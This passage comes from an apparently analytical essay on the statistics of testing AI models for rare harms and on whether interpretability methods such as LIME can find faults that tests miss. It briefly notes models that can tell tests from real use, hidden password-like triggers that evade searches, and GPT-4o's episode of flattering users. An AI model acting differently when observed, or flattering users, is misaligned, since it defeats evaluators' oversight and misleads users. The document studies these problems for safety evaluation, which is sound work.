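| 0.001% | 99.5% | 299,572 |

Kaur measures the strength of the evidence with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result would be under two hypotheses. Suppose a tester thinks a model's harm rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or half that. For 520 clean prompts the ratio is

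(0.999 / 0.9995)⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.77

so the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to about 44%. If the choice is between 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07 and the probability falls to about 7%. The weak result at 0.1% is not just a consequence of comparing two similar rates. Even against a model that never gives a harmful answer, the ratio would be 0.59.

One harmful answer among the 520 can be evidence for a higher or a lower harm rate, depending on which rates are being compared. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, it raises the probability of the higher rate to about 61%. If the rate is either 1% or 0.5%, it lowers that probability to about 13%, because a model with a 1% harm rate would be expected to give about five harmful answers. This applies only to estimating a rate. One confirmed example is enough to prove that the model can produce a dangerous answer, while 520 refusals don't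 rule it out.

The strength of evidence a developer needs depends on how bad each kind of error would be. Kaur applies the same reasoning as the clinic's threshold rule, so the developer releases the model only if the expected loss from releasing an unsafe model is below the expected loss from an unnecessary delay. Suppose releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as the delay, and the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before the test. The test results then have to be at most 1% as likely from an unsafe model as from a safe one, which is a likelihood ratio of 0.01 or lower. If "unsafe" means a harm rate of 1% and "safe" means half that, the developer needs 915 test prompts with no harmful responses. With rates of 0.01% and 0.005%, the developer needs 92,097.

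Comparing two models' harm rates takes more data than putting an upper limit on one model's rate. Kaur calculates that a developer needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance is about 23%. A company could therefore have good evidence that its new model's harm rate is below 1% but poor evidence that the model is safer than the old one.

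Kaur acknowledges that these harm rates are assumed, not measured, and few estimates have been published for leading models. The calculations are simple and don't depend on the estimates, but it is often unknown which row of the table applies to a particular danger. The number of requests also matters. A developer who has tested 299 prompts and seen no harmful answers can't rule out a harm rate of 0.9%, which would mean 9,000 harmful answers per million requests of that kind.

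### Which trials are independent

All these formulas multiply probabilities, which is valid only if the trials are independent given the failure rate. Test prompts often aren't independent, because their writers produce many variations on a few templates. If a model refuses one version of a request, it will probably refuse the next. In the extreme case, 520 rewordings that always get the same response provide only as much evidence as a single trial.

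Statisticians adjust for correlated results by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between results in the same family. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones, and the limit on the failure rate rises from about 0.6% to 1.1%. With families of 25 and the same correlation, they are equivalent to about 153. Kaur warns that using the reduced number in the formula for the limit gives only a rough approximation, though any positive correlation makes a misleading clean result more likely.

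The tester also has to define what counts as one trial. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2. Anthropic used 328 prompts, sampled five answers to each, and reported that four prompts had produced at least one answer worse than a standard refusal. That supports a failure rate between 0.33% and 3.09% of prompts. But users receive individual answers, and readers can't calculate the failure rate per answer because the report doesn't give the number of bad answers among the 1,640.

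The gap between the number of prompts and the number of independent trials is larger when human testers adapt as they go. If an expert sends a hundred prompts and bases each on the previous reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. Another independent trial would require a new campaign with a different tester or starting point.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

Testers can count only the failures they recognise. Butler and Finelli note that someone has to determine whether each output is correct, which can take much longer than producing it. A program can check some outputs, such as a sorted list, but two doctors reading a summary of a patient's history may disagree about whether an omission matters.

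Automated scoring makes large tests practical but replaces the question people care about with a simpler one. For *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) needed to score very many answers to requests for dangerous chemical and biological instructions. In one experiment, they counted an answer as useful to an attacker if it contained a chosen keyword. A safety warning that mentioned the keyword would count as useful, while correct instructions without it would not.

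Scoring errors weaken the rule of three. If a scorer detects only half of all failures, n apparently clean trials support a failure rate below 6/n instead of 3/n. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, a model with no failures will still get about five flags in 520 prompts. People can check five flags by hand, but finding missed failures would require reading answers the scorer had passed.

Kaur treats the harm rate as a property of the model, the test procedure and the scoring rule together. A stricter rule can make rare dangers easier to study, because testers who count partial help with a dangerous request as well as complete instructions may see enough cases to estimate a rate. They then need evidence about how often partial help leads to the harm they originally wanted to measure.

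Sometimes the right answer for a test case isn't available. Testing more inpatients in the pneumonia study would not have shown how many deaths home treatment would have caused.

### When the tests differ from real use

The rule of three applies only to the kind of cases in the test. Kaur points out that without an assumption linking test and deployment, a clean test places no limit on the failure rate in deployment, because all the failures could lie in situations that are rare in the test but common in deployment.

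Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries that people had sent to chatbots. On a scale of textual similarity, the test prompts scored 0.18 with one another and only 0.06 with the real queries. The test prompts therefore don't represent ordinary use, though they were never meant to. It matters more whether they resemble real attackers' prompts, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of those to compare them with.

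Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how far a test can mislead when one condition is rare in testing and common in use. The example is a self-driving car that a company tests mostly in clear weather and then sells to someone in a snowy region. If a tester draws m cases at random from the test conditions and uses them to estimate the average loss in deployment, the expected error of the estimate is at least

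(δL / 4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

Here ε is the largest share of test cases that can have the condition, and δ is the smallest share of cases in use that can have it. L is the difference between the model's average loss when the condition is present and when it is absent, with losses on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound is a worst-case one, meaning that for any estimation method, there is a possible model for which the expected error is at least this large.

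Suppose one test drive in 10,000 has snow, the company runs 1,000 test drives, and 90% of the buyer's trips are in snow. If the car never fails in clear weather and always fails in snow, L is 1. The bound is then

(0.9 × 1 / 4) × 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.225 × 0.905 ≈ 0.20

So the estimated failure rate would be wrong by about 20 percentage points or more on average.

The proof compares this car with one that drives perfectly in all weather. There is a 90.5% chance that none of the 1,000 drives has snow, in which case the two cars produce identical records. Their true failure rates for this buyer are 90% and 0%. The safest estimate from those records is 45%, which is 45 points off for both cars, because any other estimate is further off for one of them. Multiplying 0.45 by 0.905 gives 0.41. Srivastava's figure is half that because the published proof first reduces the estimate to a guess about which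 car it is.

The bound assumes that the two cars behave identically whenever there is no snow. A real car that can't handle snow might also struggle in heavy rain, which would give the tester a clue. Srivastava says that the proof constructs worst cases and doesn't imply that typical models behave this way. The bound also applies only to a tester who accepts whatever conditions turn up. A company that arranged for a tenth of its drives to have snow would learn about the problem within a few dozen drives, so the main danger is a condition that nobody thought to include.

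If a condition appears in one test in 10,000, a company running tests at random would need about 30,000 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Some models can also distinguish tests from real use, so they may behave differently in real use even when the tasks look alike.

### Searching for failures

Testers can actively search for failures, for example by using an optimisation procedure that repeatedly changes a prompt to make a harmful answer more likely, or by briefly retraining the model to see whether a suppressed behaviour returns. A failure found this way is real, however rare the prompt that caused it, and the developer can try to fix it.

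A search is much less informative about how often failures will occur. Jones and colleagues note that it can find failures too rare to matter in practice. It can also miss common failures if it varies the wrong part of the input or keeps trying an unpromising approach.

An unsuccessful search is good evidence that a model is safe only if the same search would probably have succeeded on an unsafe model and failed on a safe one. In an illustration by Kaur, a search finds a harmful answer in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds none, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of (1 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.9) = 9. If two independent searches both find none, the odds fall by a factor of 81. But if the search also succeeds on 85% of acceptable models, finding nothing once reduces the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Reports that give only an attack's success rate on unsafe models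 therefore omit a number readers need, its success rate on acceptable ones.

To measure how often a search succeeds on unsafe models, a developer needs a reference model known to have the dangerous behaviour. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their searches find the behaviour. Even when these figures are available, they are useful only if the reference model resembles the one being tested. A search that easily breaks an obviously unsafe model may miss a failure that depends on an unusual trigger. If the trigger works like a long password, a tester who didn't already know it couldn't find it with any practical search.

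### Forecasting rare failures

Jones and colleagues tried to predict failures that a test was too small to reveal. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that gets ten refusals may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. The researchers estimated this chance for every prompt in a test, tracked how the highest chance grew as the number of prompts increased, and extended that trend to larger numbers of prompts.

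Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing a harmful answer and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-ten-thousand (10⁻⁴) chance. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The riskiest prompt in 10,000 should therefore have about a 0.2% chance, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%. In practice, the researchers fitted the trend to the ten riskiest prompts in each test. Extreme value theory suggests this pattern for many distributions but doesn't guarantee it.

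They tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using 100,000 generated prompts for each of 19 dangerous substances. When they used a sample of 900 prompts to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the correct value, compared with 72% across all sample sizes. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been off by factors of thousands. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, versus 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts' risk scores.

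Forecasts that are accurate to within a factor of ten may be good enough to decide whether a danger needs attention before release. But most of these forecasts estimated the chance of one exact sentence, which is easy to calculate, rather than the chance of any harmful answer. In a smaller experiment that used the keyword rule, the researchers predicted whether the riskiest prompt would produce a harmful answer more than half the time, and they were right in 75% of cases.

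Small risks also add up. If a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance that at least one does is about 63%, even though repeating any single prompt would almost always produce a refusal.

The method assumes that prompts in testing and in use come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when they differ, and they note that attackers adapt to the model and that people find new uses for it. Forecasting can therefore make up for too few trials, but it would fail in the snow example, because a thousand clear-weather drives contain no trend from which to predict failures in snow. The largest deployments in the experiments were also only about a thousand times the size of the tests, whereas popular models receive billions of queries.

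### Formal verification

A proof can cover every case without testing any of them. Suppose a model calculates a risk score from 30 yes-or-no conditions by adding the weights of those that are present. Its highest possible score is the sum of the positive weights, so adding those weights replaces about a billion tests. Similarly, anyone could check whether the pneumonia project's logistic regression ever gave an asthmatic patient a lower risk than an otherwise identical patient without asthma. The answer depends only on the sign of one weight, and it holds for all possible patients.

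Neural networks are harder to verify. In a common design, each unit is either active or inactive, so the number of possible patterns of active and inactive units doubles with every unit added. An exact proof may therefore have to deal with the same exponential growth in combinations as testing. Approximate methods avoid this by calculating a range that is certain to contain the output, but if the range is too wide, they can't confirm a true property.

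*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) describes formal verification as checking a model against properties that encode its main requirements. Someone therefore has to write those requirements precisely. "Asthma must never lower the predicted risk" is easy to write once someone suspects a problem. "The car must stop for pedestrians" is much harder, because the property has to define a pedestrian in terms of the pixels that reach the camera. A developer can prove a simpler property, such as that no small change to any pixel in a given photograph changes the label, but that proof does not cover a pedestrian in a different pose.

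Littlewood and Strigini identify two further problems with proofs. People and proof-checking programs make mistakes, though better techniques can reduce them. More fundamentally, a proof is about a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. For example, a proof that a braking system always stops the car within 50 metres depends on assumptions about the tyres and the road.

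Proofs are most useful for narrow requirements that people can state exactly. They can rule out some failures completely, which no number of passed tests can do. But a model can meet every stated requirement and still fail in a way the requirements don't cover.

### Limited release and monitoring

A developer can also release the model to a small group and monitor the results. The cases then come from real use, including situations nobody thought to list. If a pilot produces 3,000 cases and no failures, the rule of three supports a failure rate below 0.1% for users like those in the pilot.

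A failure rate just below 0.1% could still produce nearly 10,000 failures in a full release with ten million cases. The first users may also differ from later ones. A hospital that volunteers for a pilot may have more staff to catch errors, and attackers may ignore a system with few users.

Releasing the model in stages limits the number of people exposed before the first failure appears and lets the developer stop soon afterward, but it doesn't make the model safer. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a stage that adds a nineteenth, or about 5%, to the total use so far has a 95% chance of passing without a failure. Going from 1,000 cases to a million at that pace takes about 135 stages. The chance that all of them are free of failures is one in a thousand, the same as if the developer had expanded all at once. The formula assumes that the developer has no other evidence about the model,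 so it underestimates the chance of avoiding failure for a system with a good record elsewhere.

Monitoring can sometimes warn the developer before the first failure. Jones and colleagues suggest estimating the chance of a harmful answer for each query as it arrives and tracking the highest estimate. If the highest estimate is rising, the developer can forecast how long the release can safely continue. Because the estimates use current queries, they are less vulnerable to distribution shift than a forecast made before release.

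Fixing a program creates new uncertainty because, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, the fix can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes. They add that the only apparent way to gain confidence in the fixed program is to run it for a long time without trouble. Engineers in other fields, they note, build trust by making small changes to designs with a good record. Retraining a neural network, by contrast, can change all its weights at once, so the old version's good record may be poor evidence about the new one.

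Some harms are too serious for this approach because even one failure is unacceptable. Others may go unnoticed. If a hospital had used the pneumonia model to send asthmatic patients home, it might have learned of the mistake only after several had died, and only if someone had connected their deaths with the model. The Pittsburgh researchers discovered the asthma rule by reading it, before the model had sent anyone home. This is one reason people look to explanations for evidence that tests don't provide.

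## The argument that explanations can fill the gap

All eight pneumonia models did well on the held-out test, and the asthma rule came to light only because people could read one of them. Cases like this have persuaded many people that explanations of a model's reasoning can catch faults that objectives and tests miss. The argument has four premises:

1. The objective omits things that matter in use.
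2. Developers can't specify or test all of those things beforehand.
3. A person who sees the model's reasons can recognise a fault they could not have specified.
4. The reasons shown are faithful to what the model computes, and they bear on the cases that matter.

If all four are true, explanations reduce the risk of deployment by more than testing alone.

Doshi-Velez and Kim call interpretability a popular fallback for criteria, such as safety, that nobody can fully quantify. The argument is that if a system can explain its reasoning, people can check whether the reasoning is sound without a list of everything that could go wrong. The asthma case fits all four premises. The loss did not account for how treatment would change, nobody had thought to test the effect of asthma, people with medical knowledge saw that the rule was backwards, and the rule they read was part of the model itself.

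### Stating the missing aims directly

Developers can sometimes add what the objective omits. Lipton suggests richer loss functions and performance metrics as one remedy, and gives cost-sensitive learning as an example. If a clinic knows that a missed case is as harmful as 20 false alarms, it needs a decision threshold that reflects this, and an explanation would add little. He is less hopeful about aims such as fairness, because people struggle to define success precisely.

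In some areas, formal criteria have replaced explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim grant that researchers in fairness and privacy formalized their criteria and then made rigorous progress without interpretability. For example, a regulator could require that a lender's approval rates for two groups differ by no more than two percentage points. An auditor could check this from the lender's decisions alone.

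In 2020, the philosopher Maya Krishnan extended this into a general argument against requiring interpretability. *Against Interpretability* (Pedeferri, 2021) summarises her as arguing that people want interpretability as a means to other ends, such as fairness and privacy, and should therefore pursue those ends with whatever tools work. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) quotes her complaint that the focus on interpretability "artificially constrains the solution space".

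If a hospital worries that its X-ray model uses the labels printed on the images, it can crop them out, which is simpler and more certain than explaining each prediction. But in *The Allure of Simplicity*, a philosophical study of machine learning in medicine, Grote (2023) doubts that such fixes are enough, because images contain too many possible confounders to remove them all. Larger and more varied datasets would also help, but privacy rules make medical data hard to share.

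Somebody must also identify a fault before fixing it directly. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. Nobody built gender bias into them on purpose, and researchers noticed it only afterwards. Krishnan's argument is therefore most convincing for aims that people can already state. She does not claim a decisive case for abandoning interpretability, and her argument leaves room for using explanations to discover which aims are missing.

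### Recognising an unforeseen fault

Some faults are obvious once a person sees which features a model relied on. Grote cites a 2021 study of models that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays. Many of the models relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. A person can tell that a text marker isn't a symptom without having a theory of Covid-19.

Reasons that involve the body itself are harder to judge. Grote points out that medical knowledge is incomplete and that many diseases have no known biomarkers. If a model relies on an unfamiliar region of a scan, a doctor may not be able to tell whether it has found a quirk of the images or a real sign of disease that people have missed, and so could reject a good reason or accept a bad one.

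Readers also notice a model's faults mainly when those faults contradict their expectations. Suppose intensive care had reduced the death rate of asthmatic patients only to the average. The asthma term in the model would then have been about zero, and a reader could easily have overlooked it. Sending those patients home would still have deprived them of the care that kept them alive.

People may accept a reason because it sounds right. Lipton compares this with hiring and college admissions, where praise for "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised racial or gender discrimination. He warns that developers who tune explanations to satisfy users could, deliberately or not, make them similarly plausible and misleading.

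The argument can still hold despite these objections if readers catch enough faults to justify the effort. Suppose a model has 46 terms, three of them faulty, and a doctor flags 60% of the faulty terms and 20% of the sound ones. On average, the doctor flags about two faulty terms and nine sound ones. Investigating all 11 might take a few days and could prevent deaths. Deleting them without investigation would discard a lot of useful information.

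Shen (2022), a critic of interpretability, accepts in *Trust in AI* that people can recognise a fault before they can define it. For example, a person who understands how a model works may conclude that it is unfair and only later identify which definition of fairness it violates.

### Plausible explanations that are not faithful

A reader's judgement is useful only if the explanation matches the model. Lipton separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which gives other useful information about a trained model. He describes a system in which one model learned to play a game and a second learned to describe strategies by imitating human players' explanations. The second model could give a sensible explanation for a move that the first had chosen for a different reason.

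In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that post-hoc explanations of a black box "must be wrong". A black box is a model that is too complicated to understand or that its owner keeps secret, and the explanation is usually a simpler model that approximates it. She reasons that if the simpler model matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the original on 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and the user may not know which cases those are.

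Agreement on 90% of cases is an average, so it has the same weaknesses as average accuracy. The disagreements could all fall within one group of patients that makes up 10% of the data. And if the explanation relies on a feature that is only correlated with the one the model uses, agreement may drop sharply when the correlation changes.

Rudin's main example is a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested after release from prison. Suppose it uses age and criminal history but not race. Because age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, an explanation based on race could match most of the model's predictions while misdescribing how the model makes them. Changing only the recorded race would change the explanation's prediction but not the model's. Rudin argues that the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts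 use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica fitted its own model, found that race mattered in it, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

An explanation can also be accurate but give the reader little information. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect a prediction. Rudin shows maps for one photograph that look essentially the same whether they explain the label "Siberian husky" or "transverse flute". Grote similarly argues that a saliency map of a medical scan shows a doctor where to look but not what to see there.

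Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong proves less than it seems to. It shows that no short account can reproduce every prediction of a model that has no short description. But a partial explanation can still be faithful about the part it covers. For example, "This model never uses race" could be completely true of a model with a billion parameters, even though it leaves out almost everything the model does.

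A completely accurate explanation can also be unhelpful. Krishnan distinguishes the causes of an output from a justification for it. According to Pedeferri, she compares a causal account of a neural network to a person who answers "why do you think that?" by describing which neurons fired. A full list of weights and calculations would be faithful, but a doctor could not use it to judge whether the reasoning was sound. Some simplification is therefore necessary. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) defends simplified explanations in science but acknowledges that experiments have revealed limitations in current methods.

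### Models that people can read

Rudin would simplify the model instead of the explanation. One of her methods looks for the logical model f, such as a list of if-then rules, that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ at 0.01, the procedure adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. CORELS, a method of this kind, produced three rules from records from Broward County, Florida. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. For everyone else, the model predicts no arrest.

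On the Broward County data, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks make a mistake in 1% of entries, about 73% of 130-entry forms will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of three-entry forms. A judge can also see that the rules ignore the seriousness of the current crime, and can consider it separately. COMPAS ignores it too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

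She denies that interpretable models must be less accurate, at least for tables of data with meaningful columns. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, different methods scored within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped the team correct the data, which improved performance much more than switching methods did. She proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid black boxes where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker proposal would require companies to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task, which would at least show how much accuracy they gain by using a black box.

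Readable models also have limits. Lipton notes that a huge decision tree or a linear model with thousands of inputs can be harder to follow than a small neural network. Even a single weight can mislead, since vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (Lipton, 2017) adds that linear models are no better than neural networks at telling essential correlations from spurious ones. Someone still has to know that the asthma rule is wrong, even when a readable model makes it visible.

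Rudin wrote that she had never found a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box. Her best evidence comes from tabular data, however, and Grote doubts that decision trees or regressions could replace neural networks for reading scans. He conditionally defends a compromise in which developers build interpretable parts into a neural network.

Grote's case study is a 2021 model for judging whether lumps in mammograms are malignant. Radiologists marked the edges of lumps on some of the training images. The network learned typical examples from these marks, and it compares each new image with them and shows the regions it matched. Its AUC was about seven points below the radiologists' 0.91. Grote prefers this approach because it uses the criteria doctors use, which could make errors easier to spot and performance more stable between hospitals. But he says nobody yet knows whether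 it reduces diagnostic errors or how much less accurate it is than an unrestricted network. He also finds it unclear why a map built into the last layers of a network should be more faithful than one added afterwards.

### A thousand explained cases

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish local explanations, which give the reasons for one decision, from global ones, which describe a model's general patterns. Suppose a hospital obtains perfectly faithful local explanations of 1,000 predictions, and its doctors object to none of the reasons. The explanations cover 1,000 cases, just as 1,000 tests would, so by the rule of three the hospital can be 95% confident that the doctors would object to the reasons in fewer than 0.3% of similar cases.

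Explaining a case can reveal more than testing it, because an explanation can show that the model reached a correct answer for a bad reason. Suppose an image model relies on grass to identify cows in 20% of photographs, and this leads to an error in 1% of those. The fault then causes errors in 0.2% of all photographs, so ten tests have about a 2% chance of revealing one. Ten faithful explanations have an 89% chance of including at least one that mentions grass.

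But explanations can't show how the model handles a condition that none of the cases contain. A thousand test drives in clear weather don't show how a self-driving car handles snow, even if every decision is explained.

The hospital also cannot safely assume that the model uses the same reasons for every patient. Suppose a network subtracts two points from the risk score of asthmatic patients under 80 and adds three points to the score of older ones. If the 1,000 cases include no asthmatic patient over 80, every explanation that mentions asthma will correctly show that it lowered the score, but the general claim that asthma lowers the score would be false. Saliency maps are even more local. Lipton warns that moving a single pixel can produce a very different map.

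Only a claim about the model's general mechanism applies to cases nobody has examined. The asthma weight in the pneumonia project's logistic regression supports such a claim, but an equally general claim about a neural network requires much more evidence.

### Evidence for a general mechanism

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the internal parts of a neural network do. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that these researchers often claim more than their evidence supports. They separate three kinds of evidence and illustrate each with a language model that refuses harmful requests:

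| Evidence | Finding | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Some internal activity predicts whether the model will refuse | An observer can predict refusals from this activity | The activity causes refusals |
| Intervention | Changing the activity changes how often the model refuses | The change has this effect in the conditions tested | This is the only mechanism, or it works the same way on new attacks |
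| Counterfactual | For one harmful request that the model answered, a particular change would have made it refuse | The change would have worked on that request | The same change would work on other requests |

The last row is another local explanation. Even if a researcher knows exactly what would have changed the model's answer to one request, applying that knowledge to other requests requires assumptions about how the model is built. Joshi and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing part of a network suppressed a behaviour on the test set, but the finding did not generalise well under distribution shift.

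The evidence must also rule out rival explanations. Suppose every positive review in a dataset is about a film and every negative one is about a restaurant. An internal feature that responds to the positive reviews could represent either praise or films. More reviews of the same kind would not show which, but a few negative film reviews could. Joshi and colleagues call a quantity identifiable if the available evidence and assumptions determine it, apart from differences that don't matter for the question.

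*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that this problem persists even under strict causal tests. The researchers found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour that all predicted it and fitted the network's internal states. Some involved different algorithms, and others located the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The paper also considers the reply that several explanations may be acceptable if they all help people predict or control the model.

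Whether that reply works depends on what the possible explanations imply for unseen cases. If a program turns 2 into 4, it may be adding two or doubling. Given 3, it would return 5 if it adds two and 6 if it doubles, so a user needs to know which explanation is right. "Multiplies by two" and "adds the number to itself" also describe different calculations, but they give the same answer for every number, so someone who only wants to predict the output can use either.

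A general claim therefore becomes credible when it correctly predicts behaviour in conditions unlike those in which researchers found it. For example, if a network classifies digits by colour, it should fail when the colours are reversed. This prediction still has to be tested, but researchers can use the explanation to choose that test from a vast number of possible ones.

Finding a fault is also much easier than showing that there are none. One confirmed mechanism can show that a model uses colour, but showing that it contains no dangerous reasoning requires an account of everything it computes. *Safety Cases* (2024) judged that such an argument could be strong in principle, since it would cover all of the model's computations, but hard to make in practice because interpretability tools might miss details. It said that the tools available at the time gave evaluators only a hazy understanding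 of a model.

### Whether observed behaviour is enough

Shen argues that the ability to run a model on any input is sufficient for evaluating trust in it, and that interpretability is unnecessary. In this account, trusting a model means expecting it to meet a contract that specifies the tasks, the distribution of cases and what counts as success. Someone who can run the model at will can collect evidence about whether it will meet that contract. Shen adds that for complex models, interpretability without running the model isn't sufficient, since programmers still test programs they have proved correct.

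Being able to run a model doesn't give evaluators future cases or the right answers to them. Shen recognises this and says that evaluators without data from the conditions in which the model will be used must infer its behaviour from substitutes, as the pneumonia researchers did when they used deaths in hospital to judge the risk at home.

Black-box access could still have exposed the asthma rule. A researcher could have compared the neural network's predictions for the same patient with and without asthma. Changing each of the 46 findings in turn would have taken only a few dozen runs per patient. The resulting list of effects, which a doctor could read, would have been an explanation obtained from behaviour alone. So Shen is right that nobody had to inspect the network's internals, but a person still had to judge the reasons behind its predictions. The method needs many more runs when findings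 interact, because 46 findings form 1,035 pairs and 15,180 groups of three.

Shen accepts that interpretability has advantages, especially when data are scarce or the contract is vague. It is also good at exposing limitations. For example, a developer who finds that an image model identifies chocolate sauce by the spoon beside it can predict that the model will fail on pictures of sauce without spoons. Shen considers interpretability much weaker as positive evidence, because even dozens of signs that a model has learned the right things don't establish that it will perform well.

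In medicine, the philosopher Alex John London has defended a similar view. Doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanisms they don't fully understand if trials show a benefit, and he would judge models by the same standard. Grote replies that a model's results often don't transfer as well as a drug's. He cites a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during training but could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor. He also objects that good average performance doesn't guarantee a reliable answer for an individual patient, and that a doctor who must defer to the model can't discuss its reasons with the patient.

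The eye-disease example is a good reason to repeat trials in new hospitals, but a weaker argument for explanations. An explanation of how the model recognised the disease would not have revealed that the hospital was badly lit. The hospital's staff could have discovered the problem by testing the model on a few dozen of their own images.

### Potts's division of labour

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an August 2025 essay, Potts asks what he would do if his livelihood depended on judging the risk of a model. For the near term, he would rely on large teams of people and AI systems that try to make the model misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, partly to support those tests and partly to prepare for when they stop working, which he expects to happen as models take on more important tasks and face more determined attackers.

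Potts is an interpretability researcher, but he wrote that he could not yet point to a success story for interpretability in safety. His example is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which at one point became extremely sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. People noticed the problem in the model's behaviour, traced its causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, they did not use analysis of the model's internal workings.

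This is a fair example of what behavioural evidence can do, but users could see the fault in ordinary conversations. The example reveals less about faults that appear only in rare conditions, and explanations would have to catch those faults to add much to testing. *Safety Cases* and Potts both treat stronger interpretability tools as still to be built, so Potts's plan depends on those tools being ready before the tests fail.

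*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* calls for researchers to compare interpretability with other methods in every application that matters for safety. In a direct comparison, two teams would have the same model and the same amount of time to find its faults, but only one team would have explanations.

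## How well explanation methods find and repair faults

Few experiments have directly compared explanation methods with behavioural testing, in which someone changes the inputs and watches the outputs. Most experiments compare people who see explanations with people who see only predictions, or compare a model's accuracy before and after a repair. Researchers often use behavioural testing only to establish the right answer.

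### Finding a fault with LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which can explain a single prediction by any classifier. It is a feature attribution method, meaning that it gives each part of the input a score for its effect on the output. LIME has five steps:

1. Divide the input into parts a person can recognise, such as the words of an email or patches of similar pixels in a photograph.
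2. Make thousands of copies with random parts removed. In a photograph, a removed patch turns grey.
3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks as its distance D from the original grows.
5. Fit a linear formula that predicts the model's output from the parts present, using no more than a fixed number of parts, and show its weights to the user.

In symbols, the last step looks for the formula g that minimises

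Σ exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

where x is the original input, z is an altered copy, z′ lists the parts that copy still has, f is the model, and σ sets how quickly the weight shrinks with distance.

Suppose a photograph has only two patches, an animal and some snow. The model gives a 90% probability of "wolf" for the whole picture, 80% for the snow alone, 20% for the animal alone and 10% with both patches greyed out. The formula 0.1 + 0.7 × snow + 0.1 × animal fits all four results, so LIME gives the snow seven times the weight of the animal.

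LIME needs no access to the model's internals. It summarises thousands of behavioural tests, so it differs from ordinary testing mainly in how it chooses the tests and presents the results. Ribeiro and colleagues checked its faithfulness on simple models that used at most ten known words per review, and LIME found more than 90% of those words on average. But if a model labels sepia photographs "retro", greying out patches won't show that the colour matters. And if the model's behaviour is far from linear even near the original input, no linear formula will describe it well.

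To test whether people could use LIME's explanations, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, and the two errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Before seeing the explanations, ten students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned the snow as a possible cue. After seeing LIME's explanations for the same photographs, three trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

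The change is large, and the explanations probably caused most of it. But the study had no group that looked at the photographs again without explanations, and none that saw more predictions instead. In eight of the ten photographs, the animal and the background suggested the same label, so only two could show whether the classifier was using the animal or the background. If the students had seen ten huskies in snow, all labelled "wolf", many might have worked out without LIME that the classifier was using the snow.

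### Faults nobody suspects

Snow is visible and easy to name. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the user doesn't know what to look for. They planted three spurious features in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. One was a hospital tag, added to the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty. The others were stripes and a blurred background.

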